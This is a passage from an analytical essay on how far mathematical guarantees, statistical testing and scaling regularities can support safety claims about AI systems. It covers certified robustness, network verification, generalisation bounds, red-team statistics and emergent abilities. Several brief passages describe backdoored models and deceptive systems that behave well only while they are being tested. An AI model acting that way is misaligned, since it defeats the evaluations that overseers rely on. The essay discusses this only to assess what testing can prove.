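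Simon and colleagues accept that such a theory will need to account for the data as well as the network. They cite the learning counterpart of the no free lunch theorem, which means that deep learning must exploit some structure that photographs, speech and text share. Researchers have identified parts of this structure, but not enough to predict what a network will learn from a new dataset, a gap that genetic algorithm theory also had.

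### Does the comparison hold?

These four cases are well known because something went wrong, so they don't show how often deep learning theory fails. Settings transfer is a success, but it is just as much a selected example. The test by Jiang and colleagues is better evidence, because they chose a wide range of measures and reported all the results. Several measures failed badly and some did fairly well, but they come from one area of theory and don't give a failure rate for the field. The four cases do show that these faults can occur in a large and mathematically sophisticated field, even when there are correct proofs, good results and expert agreement.

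A second objection is that deep learning is much easier to study than most sciences. Researchers can record every weight and repeat an experiment as often as they can afford to, and Simon and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons for optimism. They are partly right, since the tests of covariate shift and the correction of Adam's proof each took about three years, whereas the bandit argument went uncorrected for about two decades. But genetic algorithms were just as easy to inspect. Anyone could have printed every string in every generation, and the decisive experiment needed only a simple hill climber. Likewise, Ioffe and Szegedy could have injected noise in 2015. Being able to measure everything helps only if someone thinks of a measurement that could prove the explanation wrong. Repeating experiments is also becoming more expensive. Jiang and colleagues could train 10,000 small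 networks, but nobody can do that with the largest language models.

The most serious objection is that a failed explanation of performance is not a failed safety guarantee. The incorrect textbook explanation of batch normalisation put nobody in danger. A generalisation bound that allows an error of 100% is useless, but it cannot falsely reassure anyone who reads the number. Of the four cases, only Adam involved a false guarantee, and it did little harm because engineers could see whether the loss was falling.

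This objection is right about the lack of harm, but the reason for it does not apply to all safety claims. In all of these cases, users could measure success without relying on the theory, for example by checking accuracy on new images or the best fitness found so far. They could therefore use a method successfully even if they were wrong about why it worked. Some safety claims are also easy to check directly. Others concern behaviour that is rare, or that would appear only in situations nobody has yet been able to test, so people may have to rely much more on a theorem or an explanation. A mistake in it would then matter more than the mistake about Adam did, and ordinary use would be less likely to reveal it.

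## What do today's mathematical guarantees for AI systems cover?

Today's guarantees cover narrow, exactly stated properties. Researchers can prove that an image classifier's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly, that a network's outputs stay within limits for a given range of inputs, or that a language model's average error on a certain kind of text is below some figure. Nobody has proved that a general-purpose AI system is safe to use. As with the seL4 kernel, a correct proof can still leave out much of what users worry about.

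### Images that change only slightly

An attacker can often make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Engineers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks later broke most of those that lacked a proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee that holds against every change to the image up to a certain size.

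Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a more stable one. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to the pixel values of each copy, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

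R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof is simplest with two categories. Moving the image by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by the same distance. The worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, so that as many copies as possible cross it. The probability of the original answer falls from 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This probability is 75% at d = 0.3 and 50%, the point where the answer can change, at d = 0.64. Since the worst-case classifier keeps its answer up to that distance, every other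 classifier that starts at 90% does too. The same argument shows that nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it works for very large networks. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, combines a model that removes noise from photographs with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary photographs. However, the method must estimate pA by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

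Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly both before and after any change within the radius. Cohen and colleagues reported it for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

| Noise (σ) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
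| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Results are much better for handwritten digits. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports certified accuracy of 69% for basic smoothing and 97% for the best variant at a radius of 0.75 with σ = 0.25. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy drops to zero, which is roughly consistent with the sampling limit of 3.8 × 0.25 = 0.95.

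The distance between two pictures' pixel values doesn't measure whether the change is harmless. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each a level from 0 to 255. A radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by 163 levels, 1,000 values by about 5 levels each, or all of them by less than half a level. Brightening the whole picture by one level moves it a distance of about 1.5, so the certificate doesn't cover that change, even though nobody would notice it.

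The opposite problem is that a change within the radius can matter. Suppose a distant traffic light takes up four pixels in a driving system's camera image. Changing them from pure red to pure green moves the image by about 2.8. A certificate with a radius of 3 would guarantee that the system gives the same answer for both colours.

### Checking a particular network

Smoothing treats the classifier as a black box. Formal verification instead uses the network's weights to prove that every input in some range leads to an acceptable output. Many networks consist largely of units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one such unit receives x, another receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Each output is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2.

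A verifier can prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5 by splitting the range at x = 0. On each side, one of the units outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. The most successful tools are based on combining quick bounds with splitting. But each unit whose input could be on either side of zero may double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce about a billion. A good verifier avoids most of this work by finding tighter bounds before it splits.

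*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes what verification tools could do by July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. These results are impressive, since a single problem can involve an enormous number of possibilities, but the properties checked are modest.

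| Task | Weights | What a proof establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice meets a stated condition for every set of five flight measurements in some range | Whether the measurements are right, and whether the advice prevents a collision |
| Recognising objects indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The answer stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre | Larger movements |
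| Classifying photographs | 138 million | The answer stays the same when selected pixels change by limited amounts | Other changes to the photograph |
| Recognising questions about whether a chatbot is human | 4,000 | The answer is right for every point in a box of sentence encodings, each made of 30 numbers | The language model that encodes the sentences |

The last task is the closest to a safety problem with today's chatbots. Its designers take a sentence, generate variations with the same meaning, and encode them all as points. The verifier then checks the smallest box that contains those points. If a user's wording isn't among the variations, its encoding may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

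A network's size is also less informative than it looks. The network with 138 million weights appears in only 18 problems, and some of these change a single pixel. The competition also includes vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models. The two in the problem set designed around them have fewer than 80,000 weights each. No network containing a transformer has more than 68 million weights, while Meta's LLaMA 2 language model has up to 70 billion.

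Kaulen also trained image classifiers to make robustness easier to prove, and Ladner and colleagues describe the results as state of the art. Here an attacker may change every colour value by up to a fixed number of levels. On CIFAR-10, the small photographs in ten categories from the generalisation experiments, certified accuracy is 66% for changes of up to two levels and 35% for up to eight. The second network is much less accurate than an ordinary one, classifying only 57% of unaltered images correctly, whereas an ordinary network from 2016 got about 89% right. Even with up to 1,000 seconds for each image, the verifier left about 5% of the cases undecided.

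Verifiers are programs too, and can have bugs. The competition's organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported verdicts from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. A tool called Agate had 955, largely because a last-minute bug garbled its counterexamples. Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while real networks use rounded numbers. For borderline cases, the organisers could not define a correct answer that held on every machine. In the long term, they want tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

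### Average performance on new data

Verification covers every input in a small range. A generalisation bound covers the average over a much wider range of inputs, and the classical bounds for neural networks were too loose to be informative. Newer ones do better by using compression. If a model fits a huge dataset and also compresses into a relatively small file, it is unlikely to fit by luck, because there are not many small files. For an error rate, the bound has the form

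error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((B × ln 2 + small terms) / 2m),

where B is the compressed size in bits and m is the number of data points. It holds with high probability, such as 95%.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives the first informative bounds for language models that people use in practice. Earlier work counted each document as one data point. Lotfi and colleagues found a way to count each token (a word or part of a word), even though the tokens in a document depend on one another. This raised m to 1.2 trillion for the dataset they used with LLaMA 2. The table gives their limits on how often the model's first choice for the next token is wrong. The last column is a rough calculation from the formula, for models compressed to two bits per weight.

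| Model | Limit on next-token error | Part of the limit due to size |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 47.5% | 6 points |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion weights | 47.9% | 9 points |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion weights | 58.3% | 20 points |
| Random guessing | 99.99% | – |

The smallest model is therefore guaranteed to predict the next token correctly at least 52.5% of the time. The largest model fits the data better but has the weakest guarantee, because its size adds so much to the bound.

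In this theorem, "new data" means drawing another next token from the same source at every point in the text, while keeping everything before that point. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover new contexts, although almost every prompt from a user is one. They argue that the bounded quantity is still meaningful because an estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. That correlation was observed, not proved by the theorem, and it is fairly weak evidence because larger models in a family tend to do better on most measures at once.

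Another limitation is that the bounds hold for the compressed models but, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), may not hold for the originals.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bounded the same quantity with a sharper inequality. They found that the guarantee improves as models grow if the training data grows in proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. In a typical example, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about 7 equally likely ones. The guaranteed upper limit is about 45, compared with 50,000 for random guessing. Other recent bounds are barely better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits per token for a small GPT-2 model, when random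 guessing gives 15.62.

None of these figures measures safety. A model that accurately predicts how a fraudulent email continues has a low next-token error on that email.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bounded the share of tasks that a model gets right, which is closer to what users want. They further trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. To keep the bound tight, they trained a fairly large add-on to the model, then trained a tiny one to imitate it and rounded the tiny one's numbers to five levels. Only the tiny add-on counts towards the compressed size. With 456,285 mathematics questions, a size penalty of 7 percentage points corresponds to an add-on of roughly 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte.

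The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the accuracy Zhu and colleagues measured, and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. This result is much more useful than a bound on next-token error. But they make clear that it holds only if the tasks the model is used for come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The theorem also assumes that the original model was fixed before the training questions were drawn. That assumption would be false if the model's developers had already trained it on some of the same public questions.

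When labelled examples from the new setting are available, the developer can simply test the model on them, which gives a bound that does not loosen as the model gets larger. With 10,000 fresh examples, one can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is no more than 1.2 points below the measured accuracy. This guarantee is tighter than the compression bounds, so a fresh test is usually better for assurance. The compression bounds still help explain why large models do not simply memorise their training data, and they do not require the developer to set data aside.

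Both methods assume that future cases resemble the sample, and both concern averages. If a model gets 94% of tasks right, its mistakes could be harmless or catastrophic. Someone who wants to cause harm will also look for inputs that make the model fail instead of drawing them at random.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce guarantees about how an AI system affects the world. The verifier could produce a proof that covers every case, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

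The case for mathematical guarantees starts with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could give a model a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing the trigger. A deceptive system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Powerful AI is also likely to create situations that no test set contains. A proof that covers every situation in a world model would not depend on testers thinking of the ones where the system fails.

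The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the idea that theory can make a technology much safer. But engineers could measure the strength of steel and the weight of traffic, and build in a margin for error. It is harder to see what the equivalent measurements would be for the effects of a general-purpose AI system on society.

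The world model is the most difficult part. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires it to include all future effects that matter for safety and, where feasible, to overestimate what could happen. Overestimating handles uncertainty well, but it can make the proof impossible. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it brakes firmly and without delay. If the model allows a pedestrian to step into the road anywhere at any time, no moving car can satisfy a rule that it never hits anyone. The designer has to assume some limit on how pedestrians behave, and the guarantee depends on that assumption.

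The paper warns that tests of a self-driving car may stop being valid if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. The same change would invalidate a world model based on how drivers behaved before. Proof therefore differs less from testing than it first appears to, because people have to test the world model too. Suppose a proof limits the probability of a disaster to one in a million within the model, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall risk could then be as high as about 1%, and a better proof would hardly reduce it.

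Assumptions of independence are a common example. If two detectors each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million. The paper mentions this kind of calculation as a way to get stronger assurance. But if a shared cause such as fog makes the second detector fail in a tenth of the cases where the first does, they fail together once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

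The specification is a different problem, because proving that a system will not cause harm requires mathematical definitions of both "cause" and "harm". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that neither is easy to formalise in general, and suggests using definitions for particular contexts, or several specifications at once. Context-specific definitions seem realistic for a machine with one job. Using several specifications reduces the danger of relying on a single bad one, but it doesn't help if they all omit the same harm.

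The verifier must also handle systems far larger than the networks in the 2026 competition. The proposal's guarantees apply to an AI system together with the hardware and software around it, so a developer could put a large, unverified model behind a small program that blocks dangerous actions, and prove something only about that program. This is promising if the program can recognise a dangerous action from a few measurements, such as the speed and position of a robot arm, but much less so for a persuasive message or a long piece of code, which may be dangerous only because of what people later do with it.

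So far, the complete examples are small. Two sets of problems in the 2026 competition have essentially the same three parts, although their designers do not describe them as guaranteed safe AI. One covers control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state of the system. Each network includes the system's dynamics, the control policy and a safety certificate, a function that marks out a set of safe states. A proof shows that every state in the set satisfies the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the set. The other covers a drone flying in two dimensions. The verifier has to show that a measure resembling energy keeps falling, so that the drone settles down. The world model here is a small neural network that approximates the drone's physics, so the proof does not cover gusts of wind or anything else that the approximation gets wrong.

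In 2026 the competition also adopted a new version of its specification language, which can express relations between several networks or several runs of one network. This should make it possible to specify more interesting properties. But a drone in two dimensions is still very far from an AI agent that writes software and talks to people.

### What computer-checked proofs change

Finding proofs may soon be much less of an obstacle. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic components of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Lean is a language for definitions and proofs that is precise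 enough for a computer to check every step.

The work confirmed that the classification is correct but exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 problems that were more noteworthy. Cureton and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one of these was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and that the new proof takes a different route.

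The most important change for guarantees is that nobody has to trust a proof's author. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, whether they come from a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI model. If neural network verifiers also had to provide checkable proofs, a bug could make a tool fail to find an answer, but it could no longer make people believe a false one. Work of this kind should also become easier as libraries grow. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, from November 2026, turned a reference work of about 7,500 pages into a library that other proofs can reuse.

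Axiom wrote only about mathematics, so applying this to genetic algorithms is an inference. A proof checker would have caught the error in Holland's bandit argument, because a formal proof would have failed at the step that compares his rule with every alternative. The argument lacked a hypothesis it needed, as did some of the articles that Axiom checked. A checker would also have rejected the original convergence proof for Adam.

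The schema theorem, however, would pass the check because it is true. In the needle example, a checked proof would correctly guarantee growth that does not help the search. Checking a proof does not show whether the theorem is about the quantity people care about. A certificate might even make the mistake harder to notice if readers take "verified" to mean that the algorithm works.

Formalisation might still have helped with the building block hypothesis. To state it in Lean, someone would have had to decide which genetic algorithms it covers, what counts as a building block, and what properties a problem must have. The attempt would have made it obvious that the hypothesis had no proof and that its supporters had not yet agreed on an exact statement.

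Turning an informal idea into a formal statement is difficult even in mathematics. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes another project, in China, to check parts of the same classification. The team lists judging whether a formal version is faithful to the original text as a separate challenge, and its system passes doubtful cases to human experts. Those experts can compare the formal version with a settled definition of a finite group, but people who write a safety specification for an AI system have no settled definition of harm.

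## When can an observed regularity support a safety argument without a theory?

Goldberg thought that critics of genetic algorithm theory were demanding a formal proof that no other engineer has to supply. In a passage from his 2002 book, quoted by Burjorjee, he pointed out that "a formal mathematical proof of flight does not exist" and that nobody calls aeroplanes unsafe for that reason. He asked why the same worry should seem reasonable about a genetic algorithm.

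Goldberg was right that people can trust a machine without a proof, but passengers have better reasons to trust an aeroplane than the fact that aeroplanes usually don't crash.

### What an aeroplane has besides a flight record

Engineers can calculate the lift of a new wing before they build it, using physics tested for over a century in wind tunnels and on earlier aircraft. Each type of aircraft has limits on speed, weight and altitude that pilots have to stay within. Manufacturers test the parts separately, and the structure has to withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service. When an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause, and regulators can order changes to every other aircraft of that type.

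Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, list similar reasons for trusting non-software engineering, and add that engineers usually change a trusted design only a little at a time. They also explain that safety margins work because a physical structure responds to stress fairly continuously, so a wing that survives 1.5 times the expected load will almost certainly survive 1.2 times. Software often lacks this continuity, and can handle one input correctly while failing on another that looks nearly the same.

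Genetic algorithms had a good record but little else on this list. De Jong's test functions were a little like component tests, but nobody could state the limits within which the algorithm would work. The theory that was supposed to do what aerodynamics does for aircraft was itself in dispute.

The software that helps to fly the aeroplane is a closer comparison for AI. Littlewood and Strigini report that civil aircraft were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, but that this figure excluded software faults. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they summarised the official approach to software as requiring a very low probability of failure, accepting that nobody could prove it, and certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. Some readers called this summary a caricature. The aeroplane example therefore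 partly counts against Goldberg, because even in aviation nobody could demonstrate that the software was as reliable as required.

### What testing alone can show

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. If this is below 5%, a run of n clean trials would be surprising, so we can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

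upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

A limit of 1 failure in 1,000 requests may not be very reassuring, because a chatbot that answers a million requests a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day.

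Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this kind of reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful answers. Kaur calculates how far a result should change someone's mind, rather than an upper limit. A person might start out thinking that a model is equally likely to have a certain harm rate or half that rate. The table uses Kaur's figures to show how likely this person should consider the higher rate after a test with 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench.

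| Rates compared | After no harmful answers | After one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000 | 50% | 67% |

The test is quite informative about common harms. Even one harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would usually produce about five. But a clean result is very weak evidence about rare harms, because it is likely under either rate. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds in favour of the higher rate.

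These calculations also depend on how the testers choose their trials. If 3,000 prompts consist of 30 requests, each reworded 100 times, they may be closer to 30 independent trials, for which the upper limit is almost 10%. The trials must also resemble real use. A situation that makes up one in 10,000 uses will probably not appear among 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, so the model could fail in it every time without the testers noticing. The overall failure rate could still be within the limit of 1 in 1,000, but an attacker able to create that situation at will could make the model fail repeatedly.

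*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) considers a developer who fixes problems during testing. One of its definitions counts a failure as new if the existing fixes would not address it, and the aim is to limit, before release, the probability of more such failures. This approach is closer to what a developer needs than the 3/n rule, which ignores fixes, but it also assumes independent inputs.

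### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Under the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate of at most one per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one machine about 342,000 years, or a thousand machines 342 years.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with the evidence. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, they derive

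chance of surviving another t hours = t₀/(t + t₀)

after t₀ hours without failure. If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. So after 1,000 perfect hours, the observer should consider it an even bet whether the system will last another 1,000. To get an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer must first watch it run for a billion. An observer who starts out confident needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief, which needs its own justification.

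Fixing faults as they appear does not avoid this problem. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time between failures grew by a factor of 3.7 during testing, but this took nearly 12 times as much running time. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the rest are harder to find and removing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

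A developer's record adds only limited support. If a method has produced n acceptable systems in n attempts, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the probability that the next one will be acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the next system still has about an 8% chance of being unacceptable. The formula also requires the next system to be similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software projects. Similarity looks especially doubtful in AI, because developers intend new models to do things the old ones could not.

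In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still stood by their main conclusion. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more tests, but this raised the questions of whether the simulation was accurate and whether the program that judged the results was correct. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor about 20 years earlier. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that an international safety standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing but recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

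Better tests can make each trial more informative. In Kaur's example, a skilled red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by this team is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts on an ordinary benchmark for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But a team that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate. And if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, any number of trials will measure only how it behaves when it expects a test.

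A safety argument based on testing therefore also requires a way to infer from tested cases to untested ones. A theory can provide this, as can a regularity that has held over a wide range, if there is reason to expect the regularity to continue.

### Scaling laws

The best-known regularities in AI are scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as developers use more weights, data and computing power. A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token on average. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a choice among e^1.94, or about seven, equally likely tokens.

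Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss follows power laws over several orders of magnitude. In their results, using ten times as much computing power, well divided between weights and data, cuts the loss by about 11%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

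loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is partly unpredictable.

The two groups agreed that loss falls smoothly but disagreed about how to use more computing power. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. With 100 times as much computing power, Kaplan and colleagues' estimate implies 29 times as many weights and only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with roughly the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more data. Their formula gives the following losses.

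| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited weights | Loss from limited data | Total, including 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most of the tasks tested, scoring 67.5% to Gopher's 60% on a broad test of academic knowledge. Developers who had followed the 2020 estimate had made their models too large for the amount of data.

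Later work traced the mistake to details of the 2020 experiments. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that much of the error came from leaving the weights that convert tokens into numbers out of the parameter count. These weights make up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so omitting them distorts a trend measured mostly on small models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then removed the discrepancy in three steps. They included the final layer's computation, shortened a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and tuned the training settings separately for each model size.

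The 2022 formula also needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data from a published chart and found that the formula fitted it poorly. Their own fit puts the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference matters a great deal for predicting how good a model could ever get, though hardly at all for choosing the size of the next one.

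Developers no longer treat the 2022 ratio of about 20 tokens per weight as a rule for every model. That ratio minimises the cost of training, but a company with many users also pays to run the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest of its Llama 3 models in 2024 on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. The best ratio also depends on the data and training method, so developers fit new curves for their own data and methods. No theory yet predicts the rate of improvement for realistic models, so in 2026 the fall in loss is still an observed regularity, though a very well-documented one.

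In the history of scaling laws, the general pattern has held up better than what people inferred from it. Loss kept falling smoothly as models grew, but the advice about weights and data was wrong and went uncorrected for two years. Although that advice came from careful experiments over a wide range, it depended on experimental choices that nobody had thought important.

### Did some abilities appear suddenly?

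An ability can improve suddenly even when loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appear in this way, they can't be predicted from tests on smaller models.

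In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the cases they examined in a large collection of tasks used one of two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

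An exact-match score can create a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using a larger test, they also detected small abilities in models that had seemed to have none. A smaller test can miss such abilities because, by the 3/n rule, zero correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a success rate of up to 3%.

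The choice of metric does not explain every emergent ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with smooth metrics.

The metric that jumps abruptly is often the one that matters for safety. If breaking into a computer takes ten correct steps, an AI agent that gets nine right has not broken in. A smoother metric can give early warning, but only if someone has already thought of the danger, split it into steps and tested smaller models on them. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smoother metrics after seeing the jumps. Their results are good evidence about what caused the jumps, but a forecaster has to choose the metric before a jump happens.

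### From loss to dangerous behaviour

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the model's developers accurately predicted its final loss in advance from much smaller models. They also predicted its success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. But on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than by how it turned out, larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed the trend and got nearly everything right. The surprise was welcome, but it shows that a trend in a particular behaviour can reverse while the loss keeps falling as expected.

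Loss is also an average over an enormous amount of text, so even a large change on rare tokens barely affects it. Suppose one token in a million concerns some dangerous skill, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1 as it acquires the skill. The average loss falls by 0.000004. No scaling curve is precise enough to show a change that small, since even the two fits to the Chinchilla data differ by several hundredths.

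Predicting text is also only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The formula for loss does not describe how this changes the model's conduct. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) says that qualitative arguments currently dominate discussion of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures responsible. Like Price's theorem, such a framework can identify what caused a change in a trait without forecasting many steps ahead.

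Forecasting rare behaviour directly may be more promising. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful output, even when that probability was tiny. The paper found that the highest probability in a sample grows in a regular way with the number of prompts, and used this pattern to forecast the risk for much larger numbers of prompts. This partly gets around the 3/n rule, because a prompt with a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm is informative even if no harm occurs. However, the forecast replaces one assumption with another, that the pattern continues beyond the sample, and it still requires test prompts that resemble those in real use.

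### How training can break a regularity

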